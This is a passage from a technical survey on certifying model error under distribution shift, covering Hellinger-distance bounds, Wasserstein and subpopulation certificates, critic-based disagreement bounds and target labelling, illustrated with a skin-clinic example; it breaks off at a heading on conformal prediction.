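Let $f = M-\ell$, the amount by which the loss is below its maximum. On the source, $f has mean $m = M-E$ and variance $V$. The third vector, $w$, has entries $f(z)\sqrt{p(z)}$. Its inner product with $u$ is $m$, and its squared length is $m^2+V$. Its inner product with $v$, which we call $x$, is unknown.

1. **Use the determinant.** The Gram matrix of $v$, $u$ and $w$ lists all their inner products. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the three vectors span, so it cannot be negative:

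$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & a & x\\ a & 1 & m\\ x & m & m^2+V\end{pmatrix} = (1-a^2)V - (x-am)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

   Therefore $x \ge am - \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt V$.

2. **Relate $x$ to the target.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $x \le \sqrt{m\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f]}$.

3. **Combine the two.** If the lower limit on $x$ is not negative, squaring gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \ge (am-\sqrt{1-a^2}\sqrt V)^2/m$. Since $\ell = M-f$,

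$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; M - \frac{\big(am-\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt V\big)^2}{m}.$$

Setting $a = 1-\rho^2$ and multiplying out gives the theorem. The condition on $\rho$ keeps the lower limit in step 3 nonnegative.

This condition excludes only distances at which the bound would be vacuous, although Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) object in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* that it limits the theorem to small shifts. At the largest permitted $\rho$, the squared term is already zero and the bound equals $M$, which the loss never exceeds.

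Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, point out that the theorem's bound is not guaranteed to be tight. But no better bound can be derived from $E$, $V$ and $M$ alone, because for any possible mean and variance, there is a loss that takes only the value $M$ and one lower value, and whose worst case equals the bound. Someone who knows the full distribution of a model's losses may be able to prove a tighter bound.

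The bound depends strongly on the variance of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1, and with $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 0.200 if the standard deviation is 0.3, the largest possible for this mean. It falls to 0.146 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and to 0.118 if it is 0. In the last case every source input has the same loss, so making some of them more common doesn't change the average, which can rise only through inputs that the source never contains.

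### Error rates as angles

For the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the mean is the error rate $e$ and the variance is $e(1-e)$. The user therefore has only one number to estimate. Write $e = \sin^2\theta$ and $1-\rho^2 = \cos\varphi$. The fraction in step 3 then simplifies to $(\cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi)^2$, which is $\cos^2(\theta+\varphi)$, and the bound becomes

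$$\text{error on } Q \;\le\; \sin^2\!\big(\theta + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\big).$$

A source error of 10% corresponds to an angle of 18.4°, and a Hellinger distance of $\rho = 0.1$ adds 8.1°. The squared sine of the total, 26.5°, is 0.200, so the error on the target is at most 20.0%. The bound reaches 100% when the angles add up to 90°, which happens at $\rho = 0.83$ for a source error of 10%.

| Source error | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
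|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% | 66.0% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 60.5% | 85.9% |

These figures are exact worst cases. With 10% source error and $\rho=0.1$, the worst target doubles the frequency of every input the model gets wrong and reduces the frequency of all others by a ninth. If the model makes no errors on the source, the worst target contains 2% new inputs, all of which the model gets wrong.

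The error bound grows quickly with $\rho$. For a model with 10% source error, it guarantees at least 50% accuracy only if the target is within Hellinger distance 0.32 of the source. With 20% source error, the limit falls to 0.23.

The calculation works for any event, not just errors, so the table also shows how common an event can become on the target, given how common it was on the source. A skin condition that affects 1% of the clinic's current patients could affect at most 5.7% of patients in a target at distance 0.1. Subtracting the angles instead of adding them gives the lowest possible frequency. For example, a model with 10% error on the source has at least 3.2% error on a target at $\rho = 0.1$.

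The bound is also tighter than one based on total variation distance. Kang and colleagues note that total variation is at most $\sqrt2$ times the Hellinger distance, so a Hellinger distance of 0.1 lets the probability of any event change by at most 14.1 percentage points. A 10% source error could then rise to 24.1%, compared with 20.0% under the Hellinger bound. A 1% source error could rise to 15.1%, compared with 5.7%. The Hellinger bound is tighter because the distance gives more weight to changes in rare events, so a small distance limits how much a rare error can grow.

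Weber and colleagues also bound the AUC, a common measure for medical tests. It is the probability that a random melanoma photograph gets a higher risk score than a random benign one. Changing the share of melanomas does not affect it, so only changes within each class matter. If the distribution of photographs in each class shifts by a Hellinger distance of at most $\rho$, the distribution of pairs, with one photograph from each class, shifts by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. At $\rho=0.1$, an AUC of 95% can fall to 83.0% at worst. This certificate requires scores from the service, not just the labels that are enough to certify error rates.

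### Working from a finite sample

The clinic does not know $E$ and $V$ exactly. One might try to certify all distributions close to the sample itself, but this fails because any continuous distribution is at a Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite sample. Weber and colleagues instead put upper limits on the mean and the standard deviation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these hold:

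$$E \le \hat L + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sqrt V \le S + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Here $\hat L$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ sampled losses. The first limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the second from a 2009 paper by Maurer and Pontil. Each is assigned half of the failure probability. The bound increases with both quantities, so the user can substitute these limits for the true values.

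The combined formula printed in the paper omits the margin for the mean, which is 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence and 3.6 points for 2,000. At $\rho=0$ the formula returns the sample mean, which the true mean may well exceed, so it cannot hold with 99% confidence. Substituting the two limits directly into the theorem avoids the problem.

For error rates, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a better result than the confidence limits of Weber and colleagues, because the error rate also determines the variance. Suppose the service mislabels 100 of the clinic's 1,000 photographs. At 95% confidence and $\rho=0.1$, the limits of Weber and colleagues give a certified error of 26.4%. Clopper–Pearson bounds the source error at 11.7%, which gives a certified error of 22.2%. With 10,000 photographs and the same share of errors, the certified errors are 22.0% and 20.6%, respectively.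 A few thousand queries are enough to get close to 20.0%, the value approached as the sample grows, and the clinic can reuse the same queries for every value of $\rho$.

### What a distance of 0.1 allows

Under label shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the shares of the classes. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to two equally common classes moving from 50/50 to about 64/36, or to melanomas going from 10% to 20% of cases. It also corresponds to a target in which 2% of inputs are of a kind that the source never contained. If a share $s$ of the target is new in this way and the rest looks exactly like the source, the distance is

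$$\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

In each of these cases the certificate for a model with 10% source error is 20.0%, but the true error cannot get that high:

| Change from source to target, all at $\rho = 0.1$ | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| Any change at all | 20.0% |
| Two classes move from 50/50 to 64/36 | 12.8% |
| Melanomas rise from 10% to 20%; the model misses 28% of melanomas and mislabels 8% of benign moles | 12.0% |
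| 2% of inputs are new | 11.8% |

In the second row, the worst model makes all its errors on the class that grows. It mislabels 20% of that class, so its errors make up 12.8% of all cases after the shift. In the last row, the worst model gets every new input wrong and still mislabels 10% of the remaining 98%.

The certificate is higher because the user specifies only a distance, so it must cover targets that give more weight to the inputs the model gets wrong, even if the actual shift is unrelated to the model's errors. For small distances, this reweighting is also the most harmful kind of shift, because the extra error it causes grows in proportion to $\rho$, while the share of new inputs grows with $\rho^2$. If the model makes no errors on the source, reweighting adds no error, and the certificate equals the error from new inputs.

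A user who knows what kind of shift to expect can therefore get a tighter bound than the certificate gives. If only the class shares change, the clinic can measure the error for each class and take the worst weighted average. Weber and colleagues list tighter certificates for specific shifts as future work. The user also has to judge whether the target distribution is within $\rho$ of the source, since the Hellinger distance is hard to estimate from data such as photographs.

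### Tests on images and text

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for four large models without modifying or retraining them. The image classifiers were EfficientNet-B7, tested on ImageNet, and DenseNet-121, tested on CIFAR-10. The language models were BERT, tested on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa, tested on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a benchmark for whether one sentence follows from another. They published the results as curves, without exact figures.

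The ImageNet certificate was an advance because the method could run on a model of this size, whereas earlier certificates needed calculations inside the network. It was also the first of its kind that was not vacuous, but the formula bounds the error rate below 100% for any model with some accuracy, provided that $\rho$ is small enough.

One test of how much the certificate overstates real errors used 100,000 altered class distributions for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The alterations included making classes rarer, removing them and adding classes that the model had never seen. Every measured error was within the certified limits, but there was a clear gap between the errors and the limits. The paper explains that random sampling may miss the worst case and that the certificate also covers changes other than those in class shares.

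The second reason can account for a large gap by itself. Removing one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes shifts the distribution by a Hellinger distance of 0.23. For a model with 5% source error, the certificate at this distance only guarantees an error of at most 27.1%. The actual error after the removal is at most 5.6%, even if the model made no errors on the removed class.

The certificate came much closer to the measured error on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the source data, digits from 0 to 4 are green and those from 5 to 9 are red, so a model trained to tell the two groups apart learns to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped, on which the model fails.

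The certificate is bound to be tight here because the model makes almost no errors on the source and misclassifies almost all of the new inputs. If it made no errors on the source and misclassified every new input, the error and the certificate would both equal $s$ on a target with a share $s$ of swapped digits. The close match confirms the formula, but a user should not expect it for a model that makes some errors on the source and classifies some of the new inputs correctly.

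### Comparison with certificates that need smoothness

Most earlier distribution certificates used the Wasserstein distance, and they need to know how fast the model's loss can change. The simplest is that of Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*. For every $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the source,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell),$$

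where $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They prove that this is exact for convex losses, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its inputs.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the constant with a search around each example. They measure the size of a change by a cost $c$, usually the squared distance, and let $r$ limit its average. For any penalty $\gamma \ge 0$,

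$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,Z)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing the example $Z$, after subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost of the change. The bound is valid only if the user finds the true maximum, because a search that stops too early gives a figure that is too low. The search is reliable if the loss is smooth, which rules out ReLU units, and if $\gamma$ exceeds a constant that limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. Someone with only black-box access cannot calculate the gradient or the constant.

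Sinha and colleagues tested their certificate on small synthetic data and on MNIST, using networks with smooth units. For the penalty they chose on MNIST, the search was provably reliable for 98% of the training images. They leave the certificate's allowance for sampling error out of their plots and acknowledge that including it may make the bounds too large for security-critical uses.

To compare the three certificates, Weber and colleagues needed a shift whose size they could calculate in both distances. They used two round clouds of points in the plane, one for each class, and moved every point by the same vector $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance is the length of this vector, and the Hellinger distance is

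$$H = \sqrt{1-e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/8}}.$$

The networks were small and smooth so that the other two methods could run. The certified loss was the Jensen–Shannon loss, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the probability the model gives to the correct label rises from 0 to 1.

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser when Weber and colleagues made the networks wider or deeper, because the estimated constants grew. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed, since it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss.

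The test data suit the Hellinger distance, though, because the clouds have a standard deviation of 1, so a cloud and its shifted copy overlap heavily. A shift of 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.18. If the clouds were ten times narrower, the same shift would give a distance of 0.98, and the Hellinger certificate would be useless for almost any model. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.5 either way. Photographs are more like the narrow clouds, because even a slight tint can take them outside the source distribution. This is why Sinha and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for protection against unfamiliar inputs.

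*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a Wasserstein certificate that doesn't require the loss to have a Lipschitz constant or a gradient. Chu measures the most that the loss on any example in the sample can rise when the input moves by at most a distance $t$, and takes the smallest concave curve above this function. Jensen's inequality then gives the bound, as in the colour certificate. But the curve depends on the most fragile example in the sample. For error rates, the bound becomes nearly vacuous if a tiny change can flip even one photograph that the model classifies correctly. Chu's practical version for deep networks also needs the weights, because it analyses the network layer by layer.

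Termehchi and colleagues report a tighter bound than the Hellinger certificate for a recurrent network that forecasts a building's electricity use. They fit a linear system to the network's hidden states and calculate how much it can amplify a disturbance in the input. Their method requires access to those states and covers only shifts that are disturbances of limited size. Their bound also suits the task better, because they measure squared forecasting error, which has no natural maximum, and the Hellinger certificate requires the user to specify one.

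### Using known groups to tighten the bound

Kang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original certificate, extend it to questions of fairness. They divide the data into subpopulations, one for each combination of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and a label. Suppose subpopulation $i$ has share $p_i$ in the source and $q_i$ in the target, and that its own distribution moves by a distance $\rho_i$. The overall distance then satisfies

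$$1 - H(P,Q)^2 = \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\,(1-\rho_i^2).$$

The target distribution can therefore differ from the source in the subpopulations' shares, in the distributions within them, or in both, as long as the overall distance stays within the limit.

The certificate covers only target distributions with equal base rates, where each label makes up the same share of every group. For a hiring model trained on data in which men were hired more often, it would bound the loss on a population in which men and women are equally likely to deserve the job. In such a target, the share of the subpopulation with group $s$ and label $y$ is the product of a group share $k_s$ and a label share $r_y$.

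If only the shares can change, the worst case is the solution of

$$\max_{k,\,r}\ \sum_{s,y} k_s r_y E_{s,y} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,k_s r_y} \;\ge\; 1-\rho^2,$$

where $E_{s,y}$ is the model's average loss on group $s$ with label $y$. Kang and colleagues prove that standard software can solve this efficiently as a convex problem, and that the answer is the exact worst case. The user needs one average loss and one share for each subpopulation, all of which come from ordinary queries on labelled data.

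If the distributions inside the subpopulations can change too, the method applies the theorem of Weber and colleagues to each subpopulation. It then divides the possible subpopulation shares into a grid, bounds the loss in each cell and takes the largest bound. This certificate is valid but no longer exact.

They tested both versions on six datasets, including records from the Compas tool for predicting reoffending and a study of law students. For each dataset, they generated 30,000 random targets with equal base rates and measured the model's loss. When only the shares changed, the worst measured losses usually came close to the certificate. The gap was wider when everything could change. On synthetic data, their certificate was much tighter than that of Sinha and colleagues, partly because it has to cover only targets with equal base rates.

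At small distances, there may be no target population with equal rates. Suppose 80% of the clinic's patients have lighter skin, and melanoma affects 12.5% of them and 5% of patients with darker skin. The nearest population with equal rates is then at a distance of 0.038, so no certificate exists for smaller distances. Equal rates would also be the wrong goal in this example, since melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. The method makes more sense where past discrimination caused the difference in base rates.

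The certificate limits the average loss on a fair population, but not the gap between groups. Kang and colleagues limit that gap only under a stronger condition, that the error is at most $\epsilon$ for every combination of group and label. The rates of positive predictions for any two groups then differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the fair population.

Distribution shift also affects users who measure such a gap directly. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that a black-box fairness audit can be wrong by as much as the total variation distance between the audit data and the true population. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) addresses this with group fairness audits that hold over a Wasserstein ball instead of a Hellinger ball. The Hellinger bound is also used outside fairness, for example to certify language models that retrieve documents before answering.

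A model can also respond to shift by giving less specific answers. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model can return a set of labels large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate on almost any target distribution within a given distance. The distances are f-divergences, a family that includes Hellinger distance. In the clinic, a larger $\rho$ would then mean more photographs labelled "benign or melanoma", which a doctor would have to examine.

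## Comparing certified distances with real shifts

A Hellinger certificate applies to data from a new hospital or camera only if the shift is within the chosen distance $\rho$. Real shifts are often larger than the distances at which certificates are useful. Unlabelled data from the target can reveal a large shift but can rarely rule one out.

### Measured losses of accuracy on two natural shifts

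Camelyon17, part of the WILDS collection of natural distribution shifts, contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour. The hospitals stain their slides differently. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of them use the same type of scanner, and the other two each use a different type.

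*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a DenseNet-121 trained on three of the hospitals was 96.6% accurate on new images from those three, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the other two. With a source error of 3.4%, the certificate of Weber and colleagues at $\rho=0.1$ limits the target error to 10.3%. The actual errors, 21.3% and 32.7%, can exceed this limit because both hospitals lie outside the certified set. Solving the bound for $\rho$ shows that, sampling error aside, such increases are possible only at distances of at least 0.21 and 0.30.

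The second example is a set of satellite images in 62 categories of buildings and land use. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) compared four models on images taken up to 2013 and on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy up to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018 | Africa only, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 61% | 56% | 38% |
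| DenseNet-121, ordinary training | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet-121, trained for invariance across domains | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

For the DenseNet with ordinary training, the certificate at $\rho = 0.1$ bounds the error at 53.1%. The measured error on the later images was 47% overall, which is within the bound. In Africa the error was 67%, so the African images are at a distance of at least 0.20 from the source.

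### Why unlabelled data can reveal a large shift but not rule one out

Suppose the clinic has unlabelled photographs from the new camera. It can train a second classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs, and test it on fresh data with equal numbers of each. If this classifier is right a share $a$ of the time, the answer "target" is more common on target photographs than on source photographs by $2a-1$. Total variation is the largest such gap for any event, so

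$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 2a-1, \qquad H(P,Q) \ge \sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-(2a-1)^2}}.$$

The second limit follows from a standard inequality between the two distances. The table gives both limits and the lowest error that the Hellinger certificate could then guarantee for a model with 10% source error.

| Accuracy at telling source from target | Total variation at least | Hellinger at least | Certified error at best |
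|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 16.8% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 25.0% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 56.0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 90.0% |

If the second classifier is 90% accurate, any valid certificate of this kind allows an error of 90% or more, however small the actual loss of accuracy. For example, if the new camera printed a date in the corner of each photograph, the second classifier could separate the two sets perfectly, and the Hellinger distance would be 1 even if the diagnostic model ignored the date. Sampling error changes the result only a little. If the second classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test photographs right, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence that the Hellinger distance is at least 0.60, and the certified error is then at least 86%.

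A second classifier that does no better than chance does not show that the shift is small, because it may have missed a difference that another would find. Even the best possible test can miss a large shift, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the source draws at random from a trillion images, and the model mislabels a random tenth of them. The target draws only from that tenth, so the model's error there is 100% and the total variation is 0.9. The clinic collects 10,000 labelled source images and 10,000 unlabelled target images. With a probability above 99.9%, no image appears twice, and the two samples then look just as they would without a shift.

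Real photographs have more structure than this, and methods for estimating the distance rely on that structure. Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so Weber and colleagues note that unlabelled target data could in principle be enough to estimate it, though they call doing so in practice largely an open problem.

Examples can give an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance when the data are bounded, because this distance treats two slightly different images as close even if neither appears twice. But in the worst case, halving the estimation error for $d$-dimensional data takes about $2^d$ times as many examples. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a Wasserstein certificate that lets the user either choose the distance or supply an upper confidence limit for it. The certificate also needs a Lipschitz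 constant computed from the model's weights, so a customer with only query access could not use it.

Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift because a change in the labels cannot be detected from unlabelled target data. If doctors at a new hospital called more borderline moles melanoma, the model's error rate could rise with no change in the photographs.

The user can sometimes reduce the shift instead of measuring it. In a Camelyon17 experiment reported in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), the AUC of a ResNet-18 fell from about 0.998 to 0.754 at a held-out hospital. Stain normalisation, which redraws each image in a common set of stain colours, raised the AUC to 0.984 and reduced the hospital's average offset from the training colours from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4. If colours followed normal distributions with equal spread, these offsets would imply a Hellinger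 distance of at least 0.82 before normalisation and at least 0.14 after it.

The colour certificate would not cover this shift. The effect of a stain depends on how much of it each part of the tissue absorbs, so the shift does not multiply each colour channel by a single factor. A customer could normalise images before sending them to a service, but this might help less if the provider trained the model on unnormalised images.

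### Worst-case parts of the source population

Instead of a distance, a user can specify how small a part of the present population might become the whole target. Li and colleagues choose a minimum share $\alpha$ and a set of attributes $Z$, such as age and sex. They then look for the subpopulation, defined by these attributes and making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source, on which the model's average loss is highest. If $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss for people with attributes $Z$, the answer is

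$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

This is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the population. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk and is used to measure large losses.

Suppose 40% of the clinic's patients are over 60, and the model is wrong on 17.5% of them and 5% of younger patients, for an overall error of 10%. If $Z$ contains only age, the worst fifth of the population has an error of 17.5%. If $Z$ includes the photograph and its label, the worst fifth can contain every error, and the bound rises to 50%. The bound therefore depends on the choice of attributes as well as on $\alpha$.

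Even the 50% figure is much lower than the corresponding Hellinger certificate. A target made up of one fifth of the source can lie at a Hellinger distance of 0.74, where the certified error is 98%. The subpopulation bound is lower because it covers only targets that contain no new inputs and in which no input is more than five times as common as in the source.

For attributes with few values, the clinic can check the size of the shift without labels. If the share of patients over 60 rises from 40% to 70%, no age group has become more than 1.75 times as common, so $\alpha=0.57$ covers the change. The clinic could also use the new shares directly to predict an error of 13.75%. Both calculations assume that the error within each age group stays the same, but a new camera could easily change it.

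When $Z$ has many values, $\mu(Z)$ is unknown and the user has to estimate it. Li and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They fit an auxiliary model that predicts the loss from the attributes, using part of the labelled data.
2. On the remaining data, they average the highest predictions and correct the result by the gap between actual and predicted losses in the selected group.
3. They repeat this with the parts of the data in different roles and average the results.

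The method needs only the model's losses on labelled source data, so query access is enough. Its practical confidence interval is exact only in the limit of large samples. The finite-sample guarantees contain an unspecified constant, so a user cannot compute a numerical certificate from them without further work.

Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average loss. On the satellite images, the four models had similar average accuracy up to 2013, and one of the DenseNets had the lowest average loss. But the fine-tuned CLIP model had the best subpopulation bound, and it was also the most accurate on the 2016–2018 images. Comparing the bounds thus identified the best model using only the older images, although this does not mean that the bounds covered the later ones.

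*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method that lets the user keep part of the population fixed. In the paper's example, doctors change how they order blood tests while the patients stay the same. The method searches for the worst subpopulation in which test orders differ but the distribution of the chosen patient characteristics stays the same. When all the inputs could shift, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution, which would be misleading if only hospital policy were about to change.

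Li and colleagues dispute the proof that this estimator corrects for errors in its auxiliary models, one of which estimates the threshold $\eta$. But the true threshold minimises the formula for the worst-case loss, so a small error in estimating it barely changes the result. The objection may therefore affect the published proof more than the estimates.

Both methods can only change how often the situations in the data occur, a limit that Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, records from an emergency department cannot be used to assess how a model will perform in intensive care, where there are events that never occur in the emergency department.

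### Using a critic to bound the target error

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use unlabelled target data without estimating a distance between distributions. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic's predictions represent a possible set of true labels under which the model would do well on the source and badly on the target. If the trained critic doesn't disagree with the model much more on the target than on the source, the model's error is probably not much higher on the target.

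Let $d_P$ and $d_Q$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which the model and the critic disagree. With $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ unlabelled target examples, the bound is

$$\text{error on } Q \;\le\; \hat e_P + (\hat d_Q - \hat d_P) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where $\hat e_P$ is the model's measured source error and the hats mark values from fresh samples. Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the service on 2% of source photographs and 22% of target photographs. With 1,000 of each, the last term is 8.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the bound is 38.7%. This can hold even when a classifier can tell every source photograph from every target photograph, whereas the Hellinger bound would then be vacuous.

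The bound depends on the assumption that the critic's extra disagreement on the target is at least as large as the model's true increase in error. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the true labels are not chosen to make the model fail, whereas the critic is trained to choose labels that would. But they note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. Without target labels, the user cannot check the assumption for a new shift and has to rely on its having held for earlier ones.

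Their critics are linear classifiers that use either the model's internal features or its logits, the raw scores for each class. A service that returns only labels provides neither. The inequality needs only the model's labels, so a customer could instead train a critic on features from a public model. However, the experiments do not test whether the assumption holds for such a critic.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by having the critic disagree less on target inputs that resemble source inputs. Mishra and Liu measure the resemblance with a classifier that separates source from target, and assume that, where the two domains overlap, the model does no worse on target inputs than on source inputs. Their comparison covers image benchmarks and one set of online comments, and includes two methods that predict accuracy from the model's confidence. The table gives results for models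 trained without domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Average gap from true accuracy, in points | Share of cases where accuracy was no lower than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, with features | 28.4 | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, with logits | 15.3 | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, with logits | 11.9 | 93% |

The confidence-based predictions came closer to the true accuracy on average, but they were usually too optimistic. They are also risky to use for a new hospital. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight large pathology models on all twenty ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals and found that how closely confidence matched accuracy depended mostly on the target hospital. Both critic-based bounds were meant to hold 99% of the time. Mishra and Liu's version held less often than that, so its smaller average gap came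 partly from being less reliable.

Domain-adversarial training causes a more predictable failure. It teaches a model to produce features that look the same on source and target data, so the critic has little difference to use even if the model's error is high. For such models, the logit version of Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held in only 75% of cases. A customer may not know whether the provider trained the model this way, but doing so requires unlabelled target data, which the provider may not have.

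The critic must also come close to the largest possible disagreement, or the bound will be too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the loss function used by Rosenfeld and Garg can miss this maximum when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. That loss compares the score of the model's label with the average score of all the others, although the critic needs only one other label to score higher in order to disagree. Their replacement lowers the probability that the critic gives to the model's label. Of the methods tested, it found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For two classes the losses are equivalent, so a service that answers only "benign" or "melanoma" would not benefit from the change. With either loss, the bounds failed more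 often than they should have when the user asked for a very small failure probability.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a bound in which the unobservable part is explicit. The user chooses a class of simple rules $g$. Let $e_P(g)$ and $e_Q(g)$ be the errors of a rule on source and target, and $d_Q(f,g)$ the share of target inputs on which it disagrees with the model $f$. Then

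$$\text{error of } f \text{ on } Q \;\le\; \max_g\big[d_Q(f,g)-e_P(g)\big] + \min_g\big[e_P(g)+e_Q(g)\big].$$

For any rule $g$, whenever $f$ is wrong on a target input, either $f$ disagrees with $g$ or $g$ is also wrong. The target error of $f$ is therefore at most $d_Q(f,g)+e_Q(g)$. Adding and subtracting $e_P(g)$ completes the proof.

The user can estimate the first term from labelled source data, unlabelled target data and the model's labels, although finding the maximum may take too much computation. The second term is small only if one rule works well on both source and target, and the user generally cannot estimate it without target labels. Stavropoulos uses the bound to study algorithms that train a new model and may refuse to return it if they cannot certify that it will transfer. The bound also holds for a model someone else already trained.

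### Labelling examples from the target

If the clinic can label a random sample from the target, it needs none of these assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error at 95% confidence is ±13.6 percentage points for 100 independent examples, ±4.3 for 1,000 and ±1.4 for 10,000. Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. The error at the second held-out Camelyon17 hospital was 32.7%, so a random sample of 50 images would typically contain about 16 errors. A one-sided Hoeffding bound would then put the hospital's error above 14% with 95% confidence, more than four times the source error.

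| Approach | Access to the model | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Labels, for error rates | Labelled source | The target is within the chosen distance |
| Li and colleagues; Subbaswamy and colleagues | Labels, for error rates | Labelled source with attributes | The target is a large enough part of the source, with the same error for the same attributes |
| Rosenfeld and Garg; Mishra and Liu | Logits or features | Labelled source, unlabelled target | The critic finds enough disagreement |
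| Stavropoulos | Labels | Labelled source, unlabelled target | One simple rule works on both source and target |
| Labelling the target | Labels | Labelled target | Future cases resemble the sample |

The labelled examples must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with medical images. The Camelyon17 images come from only 50 slides, an average of ten per hospital. A thousand images cut from ten slides can give a precise error rate for those slides, but not for the hospital's future slides. If every image on a slide were equally easy or hard, the sample would count as only ten independent examples, and the margin would be 43 points. The same problem affects any certificate computed from such images at the source.

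Sometimes a random labelled sample is impossible to get. The clinic cannot photograph patients with a camera it has not yet bought, and a provider cannot label data from every future customer. Labels may also arrive too late or only for some cases. Doctors mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious, so melanomas that both the service and the doctor classified as benign may have no correct label for years. The biopsied patients are not a random sample of the target, so Hoeffding's bound does not apply to them.

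Before the new camera arrives, the clinic must rely on the bounds that use only source data. Once it has unlabelled photographs, it can test for a large shift and, if the service returns scores, train a critic. The clinic could then choose a few hundred new patients at random and have specialists establish the correct diagnosis for each, including those whose moles look harmless.

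## Keeping a language model's error below a limit when prompts shift

Labelled examples can measure a model's error rate and, if the model may abstain, set a threshold that determines which questions it answers and which go to a person. Suppose the clinic rents a language model to answer patients' questions and wants at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, provides limits of this kind without assuming anything about the model. It assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones, though, and a new prompt template can break that assumption.

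### Setting a threshold on a calibration sample

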